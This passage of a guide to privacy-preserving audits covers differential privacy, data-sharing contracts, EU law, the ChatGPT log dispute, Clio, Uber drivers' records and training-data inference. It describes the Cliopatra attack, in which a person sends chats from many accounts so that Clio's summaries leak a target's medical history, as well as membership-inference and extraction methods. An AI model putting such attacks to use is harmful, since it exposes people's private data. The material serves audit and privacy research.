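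| Group size | Noise at ε = 1 | Noise at ε = 0.1 | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4.7 points | 47 points | 9.1 points |
| 300 | 0.47 points | 4.7 points | 2.9 points |
| 3,000 | 0.05 points | 0.47 points | 0.9 points |

At ε = 1, the noise in a group of 30 is about half as large as the sampling error, and together they come to 10.3 points. The noise takes away little accuracy if the auditor wants to know how the software would treat similar employees in future, because 30 people are too few for a precise answer anyway. If the auditor only wants to know what happened to these 30, there is no sampling error, and the noise is the only source of error. At ε = 0.1, the figure for 30 people is too noisy to be useful. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) attributes the heavier burden on minorities to their smaller effective sample. A group that makes up 1% of the workforce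 has a hundred times as much noise in its rate as the whole workforce.

The noise makes a comparison of two reports less revealing. Suppose the auditor had added it at ε = 1 to both the 12 and the 11. A colleague could guess that the woman who left had a disability if the published count fell by more than 0.5, and that she didn't otherwise. This guess would be right about 62% of the time, compared with 100% without noise. But the epsilons add up, so four quarterly reports at ε = 1 give someone who appears in all of them only the protection of ε = 4. An auditor should set a total ε for the whole series before publishing the first report.

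Each answer needs more noise as the number of queries grows, which makes the results less accurate. Hamman and colleagues reduced this error with a method that accounts for the sizes of the groups in the test set. For 40 queries about 100 people, with a total ε of 10, the average error in the gap was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 24 with standard Laplace noise. The attack then did no better than guessing. However, the formal guarantee is weak, because an ε of 10 allows one person's record to make a result 22,000 times as likely. At ε = 100, the error almost disappeared, but the attack scored 67%.

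### A contract for sharing records

When an auditor does need individual records, a data use agreement can limit what happens to them. Bommasani and colleagues printed theirs with pymetrics in full. It covered job applicants, but most of it would suit an audit of employees:

- The university could use the data only for the research project that the agreement described.
- It had to de-identify the data before use, and could not knowingly do anything that would enable someone to re-identify a person.
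- It had to keep the data on encrypted, password-protected devices.
- Only team members who needed the data could have access, and the university had to keep a list of them and a log of their access.
- It could not pass the data to anyone else without the company's written consent.
- It had to destroy every copy once the project had achieved its purpose, and no later than 24 hours after the agreement ended.

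The agreement also protected the researchers' right to publish. They had to show pymetrics each paper 30 days before publication, and the company could remove only its own confidential information. If the findings were negative, the company could begin to fix the problem and have the paper mention its efforts. Either side could end the agreement on 30 days' notice, so the company could have cut the analysis short if it expected bad results, although the researchers would have kept their right to publish. Auditors should therefore try to negotiate a fixed term.

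To protect employees, the contract should also bar the auditor from giving the employer individual rows, set a minimum group size, and limit the number of overlapping reports. The pymetrics agreement includes a general duty to obey the law but no specific duty to report a data breach. It requires the university to cover the company's losses but contains no commitments to the data subjects.

Deleting the data also makes a study's results harder to check. The researchers' access ended on December 31, 2025, so they had to delete the data more than four months before the study came out in May. If someone disputes a figure or finds an error in the code, they can't rerun the analysis. The company could, because it kept its data, but outsiders would have to trust its result. An auditor can reduce this problem by having a second analyst reproduce the results before the deadline, then keeping the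 code and the totals for each position. A cryptographic fingerprint of the dataset would also let a later auditor confirm that the company had supplied the same file. Some position totals may cover only a few employees, so the totals need the same protection as a published table.

### EU law in December 2026

*Explaining special category data* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bans organisations from processing certain sensitive data unless an exception applies. The list in *Article 4a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers race and ethnicity, politics, religion and philosophical belief, trade union membership, health, sex life and sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. Disability counts as health data. Sex and age are not on the list, so a test for sex or age discrimination faces fewer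 legal obstacles than one for race or disability discrimination.

Explicit consent is one of the exceptions, but employers can seldom rely on it. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and an employee may agree only because she fears what her manager would think if she refused. She can also withdraw consent later, which could leave the auditor with an incomplete dataset. Consent is more credible if an outside body runs the survey and the employer can't find out who took part.

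The EU's AI Act provides another route. *It's complicated* (2025) describes how the original Article 10(5) tried to ease the tension between data protection and the need for sensitive data to correct bias. It applied only to providers of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes hiring and promotion software. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted that paragraph and put a broader Article 4a in its place. The change took effect on July 27, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Providers of other AI systems may now use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, and so may deployers, the organisations that use a system, such as employers. They have to meet all of these conditions:

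- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits restrict reuse, and the organisation applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under confidentiality obligations, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
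- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it strictly needed the data.

The use must also be "strictly necessary". The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection authorities had asked lawmakers in January to keep that test. Auditors should therefore try invented profiles first, and use real employees' sensitive data only for questions they can't answer with those profiles.

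Article 4a does little for independent audits because it gives permission to providers and deployers, not to outside auditors. Its ban on access by other parties also seems to rule out giving auditors a file of employees' race or health data, as pymetrics did with applicants' race. It is unclear from the article whether a contractor working on the employer's behalf counts as another party. An outside researcher would probably need a different exception, such as the GDPR's provision for scientific research. The employer, from whom staff may most want to keep this information, now has a legal basis for holding it, but can't use it for any other purpose. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) concludes that a recruiter that collected sensitive data to correct bias and then reused it for something else would break both laws.

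One way to keep an outside audit within these limits is to leave the data where it is and send the analysis to it, as a later section explains. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes a passage from the AI Act's preamble that mentions such technology as a privacy measure.

The permission already applies, but the main duties do not start until December 2, 2027, when the rules for high-risk hiring and employment systems will require providers to look for bias, according to the timetable in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Article 4a states that it does not oblige deployers to test for bias.

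The GDPR may change too. A separate proposal on data and privacy is still going through the legislative process, and the member states agreed their position on October 21 (netzpolitik.org, *Digitaler Omnibus*). The proposal would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU, according to a European Trade Union Institute study reported in Turki (2026), *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*.

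## Using chat logs and workers' own records

Chatbots and ride-hailing apps keep a record of each use. These records show how the system treated real people, whereas a test shows only how it responds to the auditor's inputs. An auditor can obtain the logs from the provider, rely on summaries that the provider computes from them, or ask users to request their own records and pool them.

### The dispute over ChatGPT's logs

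The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other news organisations later joined it. One question in the case is how often ChatGPT reproduces the plaintiffs' articles for ordinary users, so in 2024 they asked for the relevant chat logs. OpenAI replied that it couldn't readily search them, because it compresses older conversations and leaves only details such as the date searchable.

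The two sides therefore negotiated a sample. The plaintiffs first proposed 1.4 billion conversations, then 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, which the plaintiffs accepted while reserving the right to ask for more. The sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024 and excludes business accounts, education accounts and developers who build on OpenAI's models, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

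In October 2025, OpenAI and the plaintiffs disagreed over who would search the sample of chats. OpenAI offered to run the searches and hand over only the chats related to the plaintiffs' articles, but the plaintiffs wanted the whole sample. On November 10, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to de-identify all 20 million conversations and produce them.

OpenAI (2025) objected that, by the plaintiffs' own estimate, only 0.001% to 0.006% of the 20 million conversations, or 200 to 1,200, were likely to be relevant. The others came from people with no connection to the case, who may have asked about their immigration status or finances and were not in court to object. The company cited a 2021 case about chats with an automated weight-loss coach, in which a judge ordered the parties to search for relevant chats before producing any.

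News Plaintiffs (2025), a letter from the news organisations' lawyers, called the privacy concern a pretext. The plaintiffs said OpenAI had broken an agreement to produce the whole sample. OpenAI denied making such an agreement. The plaintiffs also objected that negotiating search terms would reveal their lawyers' strategy.

Judge Wang accepted that the users' privacy concerns were sincere but refused to reconsider. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on January 5, 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* lists the protections he relied on: the limit of 20 million logs, the de-identification, and a protective order, which restricts what the parties may do with the material. He considered the users' privacy interest weaker than that of people the government had wiretapped, because users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily.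 He noted that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

### Whether a search would have been enough

An auditor might still want some irrelevant chats to check the search. If the provider's search finds little, the system may seldom reproduce articles, or the search may have missed chats that never name the newspaper. The auditor can find out by examining a random sample of the chats that the search left out. If none of the n chats in the sample is relevant, the auditor can be 95% confident that less than about 3/n of the left-out chats are relevant.

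For something this rare, the sample has to be large. A search that finds nothing relevant in 30,000 chats could still have missed up to 2,000 relevant chats among the 20 million, more than the plaintiffs expected to exist. Lowering that limit to 100 would take a sample of 600,000 chats, which is a lot of private conversations but only 3% of what the court ordered OpenAI to produce.

The same arithmetic explains why the plaintiffs wanted a big sample. They could expect between one and six relevant chats among 100,000 random ones, too few to estimate a rate. With 200 relevant chats, the margin of error would be about 14% of the estimate.

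### What de-identification did to the logs

OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* describes a process intended to remove or mask personal and other private information. The company also set access controls to stop the Times from copying or printing data that wasn't directly relevant.

Free text is much harder to de-identify than a table because identifying details can appear anywhere in it. Suppose a user says she is the only vet in a named village and asks about the side effects of an antidepressant. Deleting her name and the village's would not hide her if she also mentions the annual cheese festival there. OpenAI's objection cites AOL's 2006 publication of searches by 650,000 users, without their names, from which two Times reporters identified one of them. AOL had kept each person's searches together, which gave the reporters more clues than a single chat would.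 But a chat can be long, and people paste whole CVs and medical letters into it.

Even a good tool will leave many people exposed in a sample this large. If a tenth of the 20 million chats contained identifying information and the tool caught it in 99% of those chats, 20,000 chats would still identify someone.

Redacting too much can ruin the evidence. OpenAI delivered the sample on December 15, 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, about 950 per conversation. It had made them with an AI tool and described them as "intentionally robust". News Plaintiffs (2026), the plaintiffs' later motion for sanctions, quotes Judge Wang telling OpenAI the data was "unusable". OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions on January 22, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The plaintiffs say even this version hid some of their names and web domains, which made it harder to search for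 their articles.

Redaction software can remove a reporter's byline as personal data, even though the auditor may need to find it. The auditor can reduce this problem by giving the provider a list of terms to leave in place and checking the redactions in a few thousand chats before the provider processes the rest.

### More logs and a motion for sanctions

On March 9, 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these logs date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. The date matters because logs from after a fix can't show how the system behaved before it.

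These logs came from two datasets, of 78 million and 10 million conversations, that OpenAI had compiled for its own research. According to the plaintiffs, OpenAI had already de-identified both datasets, and had the larger one while it was redacting the 20 million. OpenAI had opposed producing the datasets, citing privacy and arguing that they were incomplete and unrepresentative. In May it told the plaintiffs that the larger one had been available to inspect since April 2025.

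The plaintiffs filed the motion for sanctions on July 9. They allege that OpenAI had tools to search its logs while telling the court that it didn't, and that it kept deleting conversations after Judge Wang ordered it to preserve them in May 2025. They also say it replaced about 10% of the conversations they had selected for the sample, although the figures they itemise (just over a million deleted and 731,402 lost to a processing error) come to nearer 9%. They say the replacements left the sample short of chats in which ChatGPT had fetched news articles from the web. They want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell the jury that the logs contain substantial copying.

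OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to World IP Review's *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*. In August it accused the plaintiffs of trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). The company's timeline of the lawsuit, which has entries up to October 30, lists no ruling on the sanctions motion.

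Deleting chats protects users' privacy but can also bias an audit. OpenAI complained that the preservation order made it keep conversations that users had chosen to delete. But if people tend to delete their most sensitive chats, the remaining logs will under-represent the system's responses in sensitive conversations. A provider could at least keep monthly counts of deleted chats, which would show an auditor how many are missing without keeping anything people wrote.

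Few auditors could afford to get logs this way. By July, the Times had spent more than $28 million on litigation against AI companies, including a separate case against Perplexity, according to *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026).

### Summaries that the provider computes

A provider can instead analyse its own logs and release only the results. Anthropic built a system for this called Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues described in *Clio* (2024). It works roughly as follows:

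1. A language model summarises what the user wanted in each conversation, under instructions to leave out names and other private details.
2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups summaries whose numbers are close together.
3. A language model writes a title and a short description for each group, again without private details.
4. The system drops groups that contain too few conversations or too few different accounts.
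5. A language model checks the remaining descriptions and removes any that still contain private information.
6. The system arranges the groups under broader headings, so that staff can browse them without opening a chat.

The developers tested Clio on about 20,000 invented chats whose topics they already knew, and it recovered the mix of topics with about 94% accuracy. This is good evidence that Clio can measure what people commonly use a chatbot for. Rare harms are harder to measure. At the rate the news plaintiffs estimated, a million chats would contain 10 to 60 relevant ones, and the minimum group size could remove them all.

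The minimum size also protects people less than it seems to, because one person can open many accounts. If a group needs 50 accounts, an attacker who knows a little about someone's chat could send similar chats from 49 accounts, so that the target's chat completes the group. Any detail in the group's description that wasn't in the attacker's chats would then come from the target. *Cliopatra* (2026) tested this kind of attack on invented medical chats. An attacker who knew the target's basic demographics and one symptom recovered the person's medical history in about two cases out of five. Checks by a language model did not reliably catch the leaks.

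Differential privacy can limit what such an attack reveals. *Urania* (2025), by researchers mostly at Google, adds noise when it forms the groups and again when it counts the keywords in each one. A language model then writes the description from the keywords whose noisy counts are high enough, without seeing the chats. This protects the target even if the attacker controls every other chat in the group. However, the descriptions lose detail, and unusual topics disappear first.

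Neither design lets outsiders check the result. The provider chooses which accounts and months to include and what to ask the model about each conversation, and an auditor who sees only the totals can't tell whether the model's answers are correct. The auditor can write test chats with known contents and ask the provider to run its system on them, but this checks only the software. The provider could still leave unfavorable conversations out of the real analysis.

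### Workers who request their own records

Under the GDPR and UK law, people can make a subject access request, which asks an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) pooled the data that 258 Uber drivers in the UK obtained this way. The records covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

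The drivers wanted to know what had happened to their pay since early 2023, when Uber began to introduce "dynamic pricing". Before that, Uber took a fixed commission, most recently 25%. Under the new system, it sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. It no longer shows drivers the fare, and it bars them from asking passengers about it.

Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that represents gig workers, requested the drivers' data from Uber with their signed authorisation. Uber typically sent back 40 to 45 files per driver. The researchers discussed early charts with 15 drivers to decide what to measure, including what should count as working time. Uber counts only the time from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger. A UK employment tribunal also counted the time a driver spends logged in and waiting for work, and the Supreme Court upheld its view.

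| Average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Including waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

These figures are before fuel, insurance and other vehicle costs. The fall is much larger under the tribunal's definition because drivers were waiting longer between trips. Among the 114 drivers with records for both years, pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07 an hour, and 93 of them earned less. Because this comparison follows the same people, new drivers joining the sample can't explain the fall.

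Uber had said that its share of fares was stable, and in the records the mean share did stay at 25%. But the median rose to 29%, and on some trips Uber kept more than half the fare. On others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Its share tended to be highest on the most expensive trips. Drivers cannot see any of this from the weekly average that Uber began to show them in December 2024.

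Binns and colleagues calculate that Uber's revenue per hour of driving, after paying the driver, rose by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70. This finding is weaker than some of their others because they don't say whether they adjusted for inflation, and the earlier period includes a year when the commission was only 20%.

They also conclude that pay became unpredictable, since models trained on trips from 2022 did very badly on trips from 2023. But a model they trained on trips from 2017 predicted pay well in both 2023 and 2024, explaining about 80% of the variation. Something other than dynamic pricing may have caused the 2022 model's errors. One possibility is a change in the data, since a field that had held the passenger's fare meant something else between February 2022 and February 2023.

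That change also left the researchers without Uber's share of fares for the year. With subject access requests, an auditor doesn't need the provider's cooperation, but the provider still decides what the fields contain and how clearly to explain them. Uber did not supply a number linking each payment to its trip, so the researchers had to match payments to trips by time. Drivers could help check the result because they remembered trips and had their own earnings reports.

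The researchers acknowledge that the study can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing from the effects of other changes at the time, such as changes in passenger demand or the number of drivers.

### Who volunteers, and who else is in the records

The 258 drivers are about a quarter of one percent of Uber's UK workforce of roughly 100,000. They chose to take part, and drivers with a grievance may be more likely to do so. The sample is also young, with 58% under 40, compared with 32% of all London's private hire drivers.

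An auditor can work out how strong volunteer bias would have to be to produce a finding. If pay actually fell for only half of all drivers, those who lost out would have to be about 4.4 times as likely to volunteer as the rest (93 divided by 21) to account for the result. That is possible for a scheme run by a campaigning organisation, though it is a large difference. Uber's varying share of fares is harder to attribute to volunteering, because joining the study doesn't change how Uber split a driver's fares years earlier.

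The raw files stayed on a laptop in Worker Info Exchange's office, and only one senior member of staff could use it. Before the researchers received any data, software removed names and email addresses and replaced each driver's ID with a code. The driver or the nonprofit could trace the code back to the ID, but the researchers couldn't. This does little to hide a driver from Uber, which has the original trips and could match the data to them. The researchers therefore discussed the risk of retaliation beforehand and took legal advice on whether Uber could challenge the study.

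Passengers had no say in the sharing of these records. The paper's safeguards are mainly for drivers, and it describes none specific to passengers. A trip record can still reveal something about a passenger if it shows that a car left a particular house for a clinic at a certain time. To measure pay, an auditor needs the distance, duration and fare, and can usually delete the addresses and round the times after matching payments to trips.

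The problem is worse when people donate chatbot histories, because a volunteer's chats may describe a friend's divorce or a colleague's illness. Software on the volunteer's computer can keep most of these details from the auditor by extracting only the fields the study needs, but this doesn't work when the study is about the text itself. In that case, volunteers can delete some chats before sending the rest, which protects other people but makes the sample less complete.

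EU law may also make large studies of this kind harder. The GDPR reform described in the previous section, as the European Commission first proposed it in 2025, would let organisations refuse access requests that people abuse for purposes other than protecting their data. A company might argue that this covers requests from drivers investigating their pay.

### Comparing the sources

| Source | Coverage | Independence | Consent |
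|---|---|---|---|
| Logs from the provider | Potentially all users, apart from deleted chats and any excluded accounts | The auditor does the analysis, but the provider retrieves and redacts the logs | Users have no say, and a court may overrule their objections |
| The provider's summaries | Large samples, but small groups disappear | Low, because the provider controls both the data and the method | Users agree at most to the provider's general terms |
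| Records that people request and pool | Volunteers only | The auditor does the analysis, and volunteers can check the provider's data against their own | Volunteers agree, but other people in their records usually don't |

Records from a modest number of volunteers can make a provider's own figures more useful. The Uber drivers' records matched the company's average, which is some reassurance that the sample was representative, but they also showed how much drivers differed from that average. An auditor who finds a similar match could ask the provider for the median and spread across all its users, to test the volunteers' result without exposing anyone else's records.

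## Working out from outputs what a model was trained on

Some auditors want to know whether a provider trained its model on a certain novel, a newspaper's archive or a hospital's files. Few providers publish a full list of their training data, so outsiders have to look for traces of it in the model's outputs.

A model's outputs can give three kinds of evidence about its training data. Membership inference uses a model's behaviour to judge whether a given record was in its training data. Dataset inference combines weak evidence from many items to judge whether the provider trained the model on a whole collection. Extraction means getting the model to output text that it memorised in training.

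| Method | What the auditor needs from the model | What else the auditor needs | Feasible if the service returns only text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | The probability of each word in the tested text | Comparable texts known to be absent from training | Only by estimating the probabilities from many queries |
| Dataset inference | Word probabilities for many texts | A comparable collection known to be absent from training | Untested for most methods, and costly |
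| Extraction | Generated text | The original, to compare with the output | Yes |

The need for probabilities is a serious obstacle. Services such as ChatGPT and Claude typically show users only the generated text, according to *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026). Auditors can get probabilities from open models they run themselves and from the few services that score submitted text, so researchers have developed most of these methods on open models.

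### Scoring a single text

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training raises the probabilities of the tokens in the training texts, so the model tends to predict those texts better than similar texts it did not train on. Membership inference looks for this difference:

1. The auditor submits a text x of L tokens and obtains the probability that the model gives to each token, given the ones before it.
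2. The auditor averages the logarithms of these probabilities: score(x) = (1/L) × Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}). A score closer to zero means that the model predicts the text better.
3. The auditor scores comparable texts that can't have been in the training data, such as ones written after the model's release.
4. The auditor sets a threshold that only a small share of these unseen texts exceed, for example 1%.
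5. If the suspect text scores above the threshold, the auditor flags it as probable training data.

The comparison is necessary because some texts are easy to predict. A standard rental contract will score well even if the provider never trained on that particular copy. Some methods correct for this by dividing the score by a second model's score. Others average the scores of only the least predictable tokens.

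### Why early results misled

In early studies, membership inference seemed to work well on language models. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) explain in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* that much of this success came from differences between the seen and unseen texts. Researchers often treated texts from before a cut-off date as seen and later ones as unseen. The two sets then differed in vocabulary, format and topic, so a method could tell them apart without detecting whether the model had trained on them. When later researchers removed these differences, most methods did no better than guessing.

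The results are poor partly because pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, typically uses each text only once. Fine-tuning often repeats a smaller dataset several times, which makes its texts easier to detect from the model's outputs.

To check for an unfair comparison, an auditor can train a simple classifier to tell seen from unseen texts by their words, without querying the model. If the classifier succeeds, the membership test may be detecting the same differences in wording.

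The best results on closed models may have this problem too. Niu, Ge and Huang estimate the missing probabilities by giving the model the beginning of a text, repeatedly asking for the next word, and counting how often the answer matches the real word or comes close in meaning. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of unseen passages, the method correctly flagged 67% of the seen passages for GPT-5-Chat, 37% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 22% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Testing each model on about 240 short passages took roughly 240,000 requests and cost between $78 and $267.

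However, the benchmark updates one from an early study that Rossi and colleagues criticise, so differences in date may explain part of the method's success. The method also puts examples of seen and unseen text in front of the tested passage. On one open model, mislabelling 6 of the 14 examples reduced its accuracy to chance. An outsider auditing a closed model can only guess which older texts belong among the seen examples.

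### Paraphrased training data

A provider that expects an audit could first rewrite its training texts. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, tested how this affects the evidence. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on texts from five sources, then on paraphrases of the same texts, and applied eight membership tests to the originals. In a third version of the training texts, they also removed headings, names, numbers and dates.

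As before, an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ranges cover the five sources.

| Training text | Average AUROC of eight tests | AUROC of the best test | Share of training texts the best test caught, with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.66–0.69 | 0.84–0.92 | 12–20% |
| Paraphrased | 0.56–0.60 | 0.67–0.75 | 3–8% |
| Paraphrased, with headings and facts removed | 0.52–0.55 | 0.57–0.63 | 1–6% |

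The model still learned the content from the paraphrases. A panel of AI judges found its answers to questions about the texts at least as good as those it gave after training on the originals.

These figures are for light fine-tuning, which adjusts only a small number of added weights. When the researchers fine-tuned all of the model's weights, the tests still scored 0.7 to 0.8 on average after paraphrasing. But Ertan and colleagues argue that even these scores may not be enough for a court, because paraphrasing shifts them and makes any fixed threshold unreliable. So far, courts have not had to rely on such tests in cases like *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which depended on documents and the company's own admissions.

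In a privacy audit, a low score is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't learned private information. A provider could paraphrase a patient's letter before training, and the model might still learn her diagnosis from it.

### Near-copies of the tested record

High scores can also mislead, because the web contains many near-copies, such as a news agency's report that dozens of papers print with small changes. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, trained 128 versions of an open model, varying which news articles were in each version's training data. They then tested articles that were absent from the training data but had a near-copy in it.

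At a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms, the test flagged 99.7% of these absent articles as training data. It worked properly on articles without near-copies, so the threshold didn't cause the errors. Weak tools didn't cause them either, since the researchers could compare models trained with and without each article, which an outsider can't do with a closed model.

Deleting duplicates before training, as providers often do, doesn't solve the problem. Liu and colleagues removed articles above a similarity of 0.8 and retrained the model. Near-copies below that limit still caused false alarms for more than 90% of the absent articles, at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%. Raising the threshold enough to make these false alarms rare made the test useless, because it then missed every training article that had no near-copy.

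Paraphrases that shared almost no wording with the tested article caused far fewer false alarms, about 10%. Together with Ertan and colleagues' results, this suggests the tests mainly detect wording. They can miss a text that the provider paraphrased and flag one that the provider never used.

The same could happen with personal records. Hospitals write many letters from templates, so a patient's letter might score highly because another patient's letter was in the training data. Liu and colleagues' test detected exposure to similar content almost perfectly, and they recommend that auditors report only that exposure, not whether the exact record was in the training data. To determine that, auditors need other evidence, such as direct inspection of the training data.

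### Adding up weak evidence

A test that barely works on one text may still work on a thousand. Suppose an auditor pairs each of 1,000 articles from a newspaper with a comparable article that the provider can't have used. If the provider didn't train on the newspaper's articles, they should score higher in about 500 pairs, with a standard deviation of about 16. If training gives each of them a 55% chance of scoring higher, the auditor can expect about 550, which is more than three standard deviations above 500.

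Comparable articles are hard to find. Articles from the following year differ in date, and unpublished drafts are less polished. With 1,000 pairs, even a slight difference of this kind could produce a convincing but false result.

Rossi and colleagues avoid this by using *natural identifiers*, random strings that already appear in many documents. One example is a hash, a string of characters that a program computes from a file, which websites often use to name images. Cryptocurrency wallet addresses and shortened web links are others. Because the format is public, an auditor can generate as many new ones as needed. The procedure is:

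1. Find the identifiers in the suspect documents.
2. For each one, generate many random strings in the same format.
3. Put each string in the original's place, leaving the surrounding text unchanged, and score the passage.
4. Rank the real identifier among the generated ones.

The identifier tends to rank near the top if it was in the training data. Otherwise it is equally likely to take any rank, because the model has no information that distinguishes it from other random strings.

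### A ranking example

Suppose the documents contain 20 identifiers, and the auditor ranks each among 100 candidates, the real one and 99 generated ones. A real identifier has a 1% chance of coming first by luck. The chance that at least four of the 20 do so is

P = Σ C(20, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(20−k), for k from 4 to 20, ≈ 0.00004

or about 4 in 100,000. A single first place would be weak evidence, because luck alone produces at least one about 18% of the time. At least two would happen by luck 1.7% of the time, and at least three about 0.1%.

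Rossi and colleagues combine several membership scores, rank each real identifier against 127 generated ones, and test whether the ranks are spread evenly. The test can detect that real identifiers tend to rank higher than they would by chance, even if few rank first.

They tested the method on open models with public training data, using 100 identifiers from each source. For three Pythia models and eight sources that were in the training data, every p-value was 0.0031 or less, below their significance threshold of 0.01. For OLMo, all seven training sources had p-values of 0.0003 or less. The seven tests on text absent from training gave p-values from 0.066 to 0.96, so there were no false positives.

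Seven tests are too few to establish a low false positive rate. Even a method with a 30% false positive rate would have about an 8% chance of passing all seven, if they were independent. A better reason to trust the method is that the auditor generates the comparison strings and can therefore make them comparable to the originals. The auditor has to do this carefully, because false positives appeared when the researchers deliberately generated strings that didn't match the originals, for example in their use of capital letters.

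Near-copies can still make the result ambiguous. If the hash of a popular file appears on hundreds of pages, a high rank shows only that at least one of them was in the training data. An auditor should choose identifiers that, as far as a search can show, appear nowhere else.

Identifiers are common in code and on technical forums, but many other documents, such as most novels and CVs, have none. An auditor can sometimes create a substitute. Rossi and colleagues changed the numbers in school maths problems, updated the answers to match, and ranked the originals against the altered versions. When they fine-tuned a small model on the originals, 50 problems were enough to detect that training.

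### Using identifiers without token probabilities

The published method needs token probabilities, and the researchers did not try it on closed models, whose training data they couldn't check. Niu, Ge and Huang's repeated queries are a poor substitute for those probabilities, because a model that hasn't strongly memorised a hash will almost never produce the right characters in 10 or even 100 attempts. Wrong answers also can't get partial credit for being close in meaning, since a hash has no meaning.

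An auditor could instead show the model a list of candidates in random order and ask which one belongs in the passage. DE-COP, an earlier method, does something similar with original passages and paraphrases. The calculation in the example would still be valid, since a model with no trace of the identifier would have a 1% chance of choosing it from 100. But these experiments don't show how often a model that did train on the identifier would choose correctly, so a negative result would mean little.

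### Checking a claim of differential privacy

Identifiers can also test a provider's claim that it trained a model with differential privacy. If the claim is true with δ = 0, the chance that a real identifier comes first among c candidates is at most

e^ε / (c − 1 + e^ε)

With 100 candidates and ε = 1, this limit is 2.7%. The probability of four or more first places out of 20 would then be at most about 2 in 1,000, so the auditor could reject the claim. If the provider made the weaker claim of ε = 5, the limit would be about 60% and the same result would be unremarkable.

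The calculation assumes that each identifier appears in only one of the records the guarantee protects. Rossi and colleagues tested the approach on small models they had fine-tuned with differential privacy, because they had no open models pre-trained that way.

### Controlling false findings

A publisher may want to know which of its papers a provider used, as well as whether it used any. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) describes a procedure for identifying the papers used. It was published in November by the same team that developed the repeated-query method.

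Each document gets a score, which the auditor compares with the scores of n documents known to be absent from training:

p = (1 + number of absent documents scoring at least as high) / (n + 1)

With 99 absent documents, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. The auditor then produces a list of suspected documents by applying the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple tests, which Bommasani and colleagues used with hiring data. A separate test compares the whole collection's scores with those of the absent documents.

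The procedure divides long documents into passages, because a model may have memorised only a few paragraphs. Each passage gets a p-value p_j, and the document's score is the average of the cotangents of π × p_j. A passage with p = 0.5 adds nothing to the sum, while one with p = 0.001 adds about 318. If a paper has one passage with p = 0.001 and seven with p = 0.5, its score is about 40. Averaging the p-values themselves would give 0.44 and hide the one low value.

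The table shows how well the method identified single documents in three experiments. In the last column, half of each tested collection was training data, and the auditor accepted a list that was up to 10% wrong on average.

| Training data | AUROC | Caught with 1% false alarms | Share of training documents on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers, in pre-training | 0.76 | 16% | Under 10% |
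| Synthetic articles, fine-tuned for ten passes | 0.85 | 15% | Under a third |
| Medical questions and answers, fine-tuned for two passes | 0.97 | 53% | About 75% |

Whole collections were much easier to detect. When half of the scientific papers were training data, the test flagged about 75% of collections of 30 papers and nearly all collections of 100. A publisher could therefore have strong evidence that a provider used its journals without being able to identify most of the papers used.

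The error control depends on choosing documents from outside the training data that resemble the ones being tested. When the researchers used too many medical records with long answers, the share of false accusations rose above the 10% limit in one setting. The method also needs token probabilities, some documents known to be in or out of the training data and, for fine-tuning, the original model. An outsider auditing a closed model usually has none of these.

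### Getting memorised text back

Extraction requires less access and can give stronger evidence. If a model outputs several pages of a novel almost word for word, the only plausible explanation is that it memorised them from its training data.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried this on four commercial models in August and September 2025, using 13 books published before 2021. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and in order. From *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* they recovered:

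- 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet
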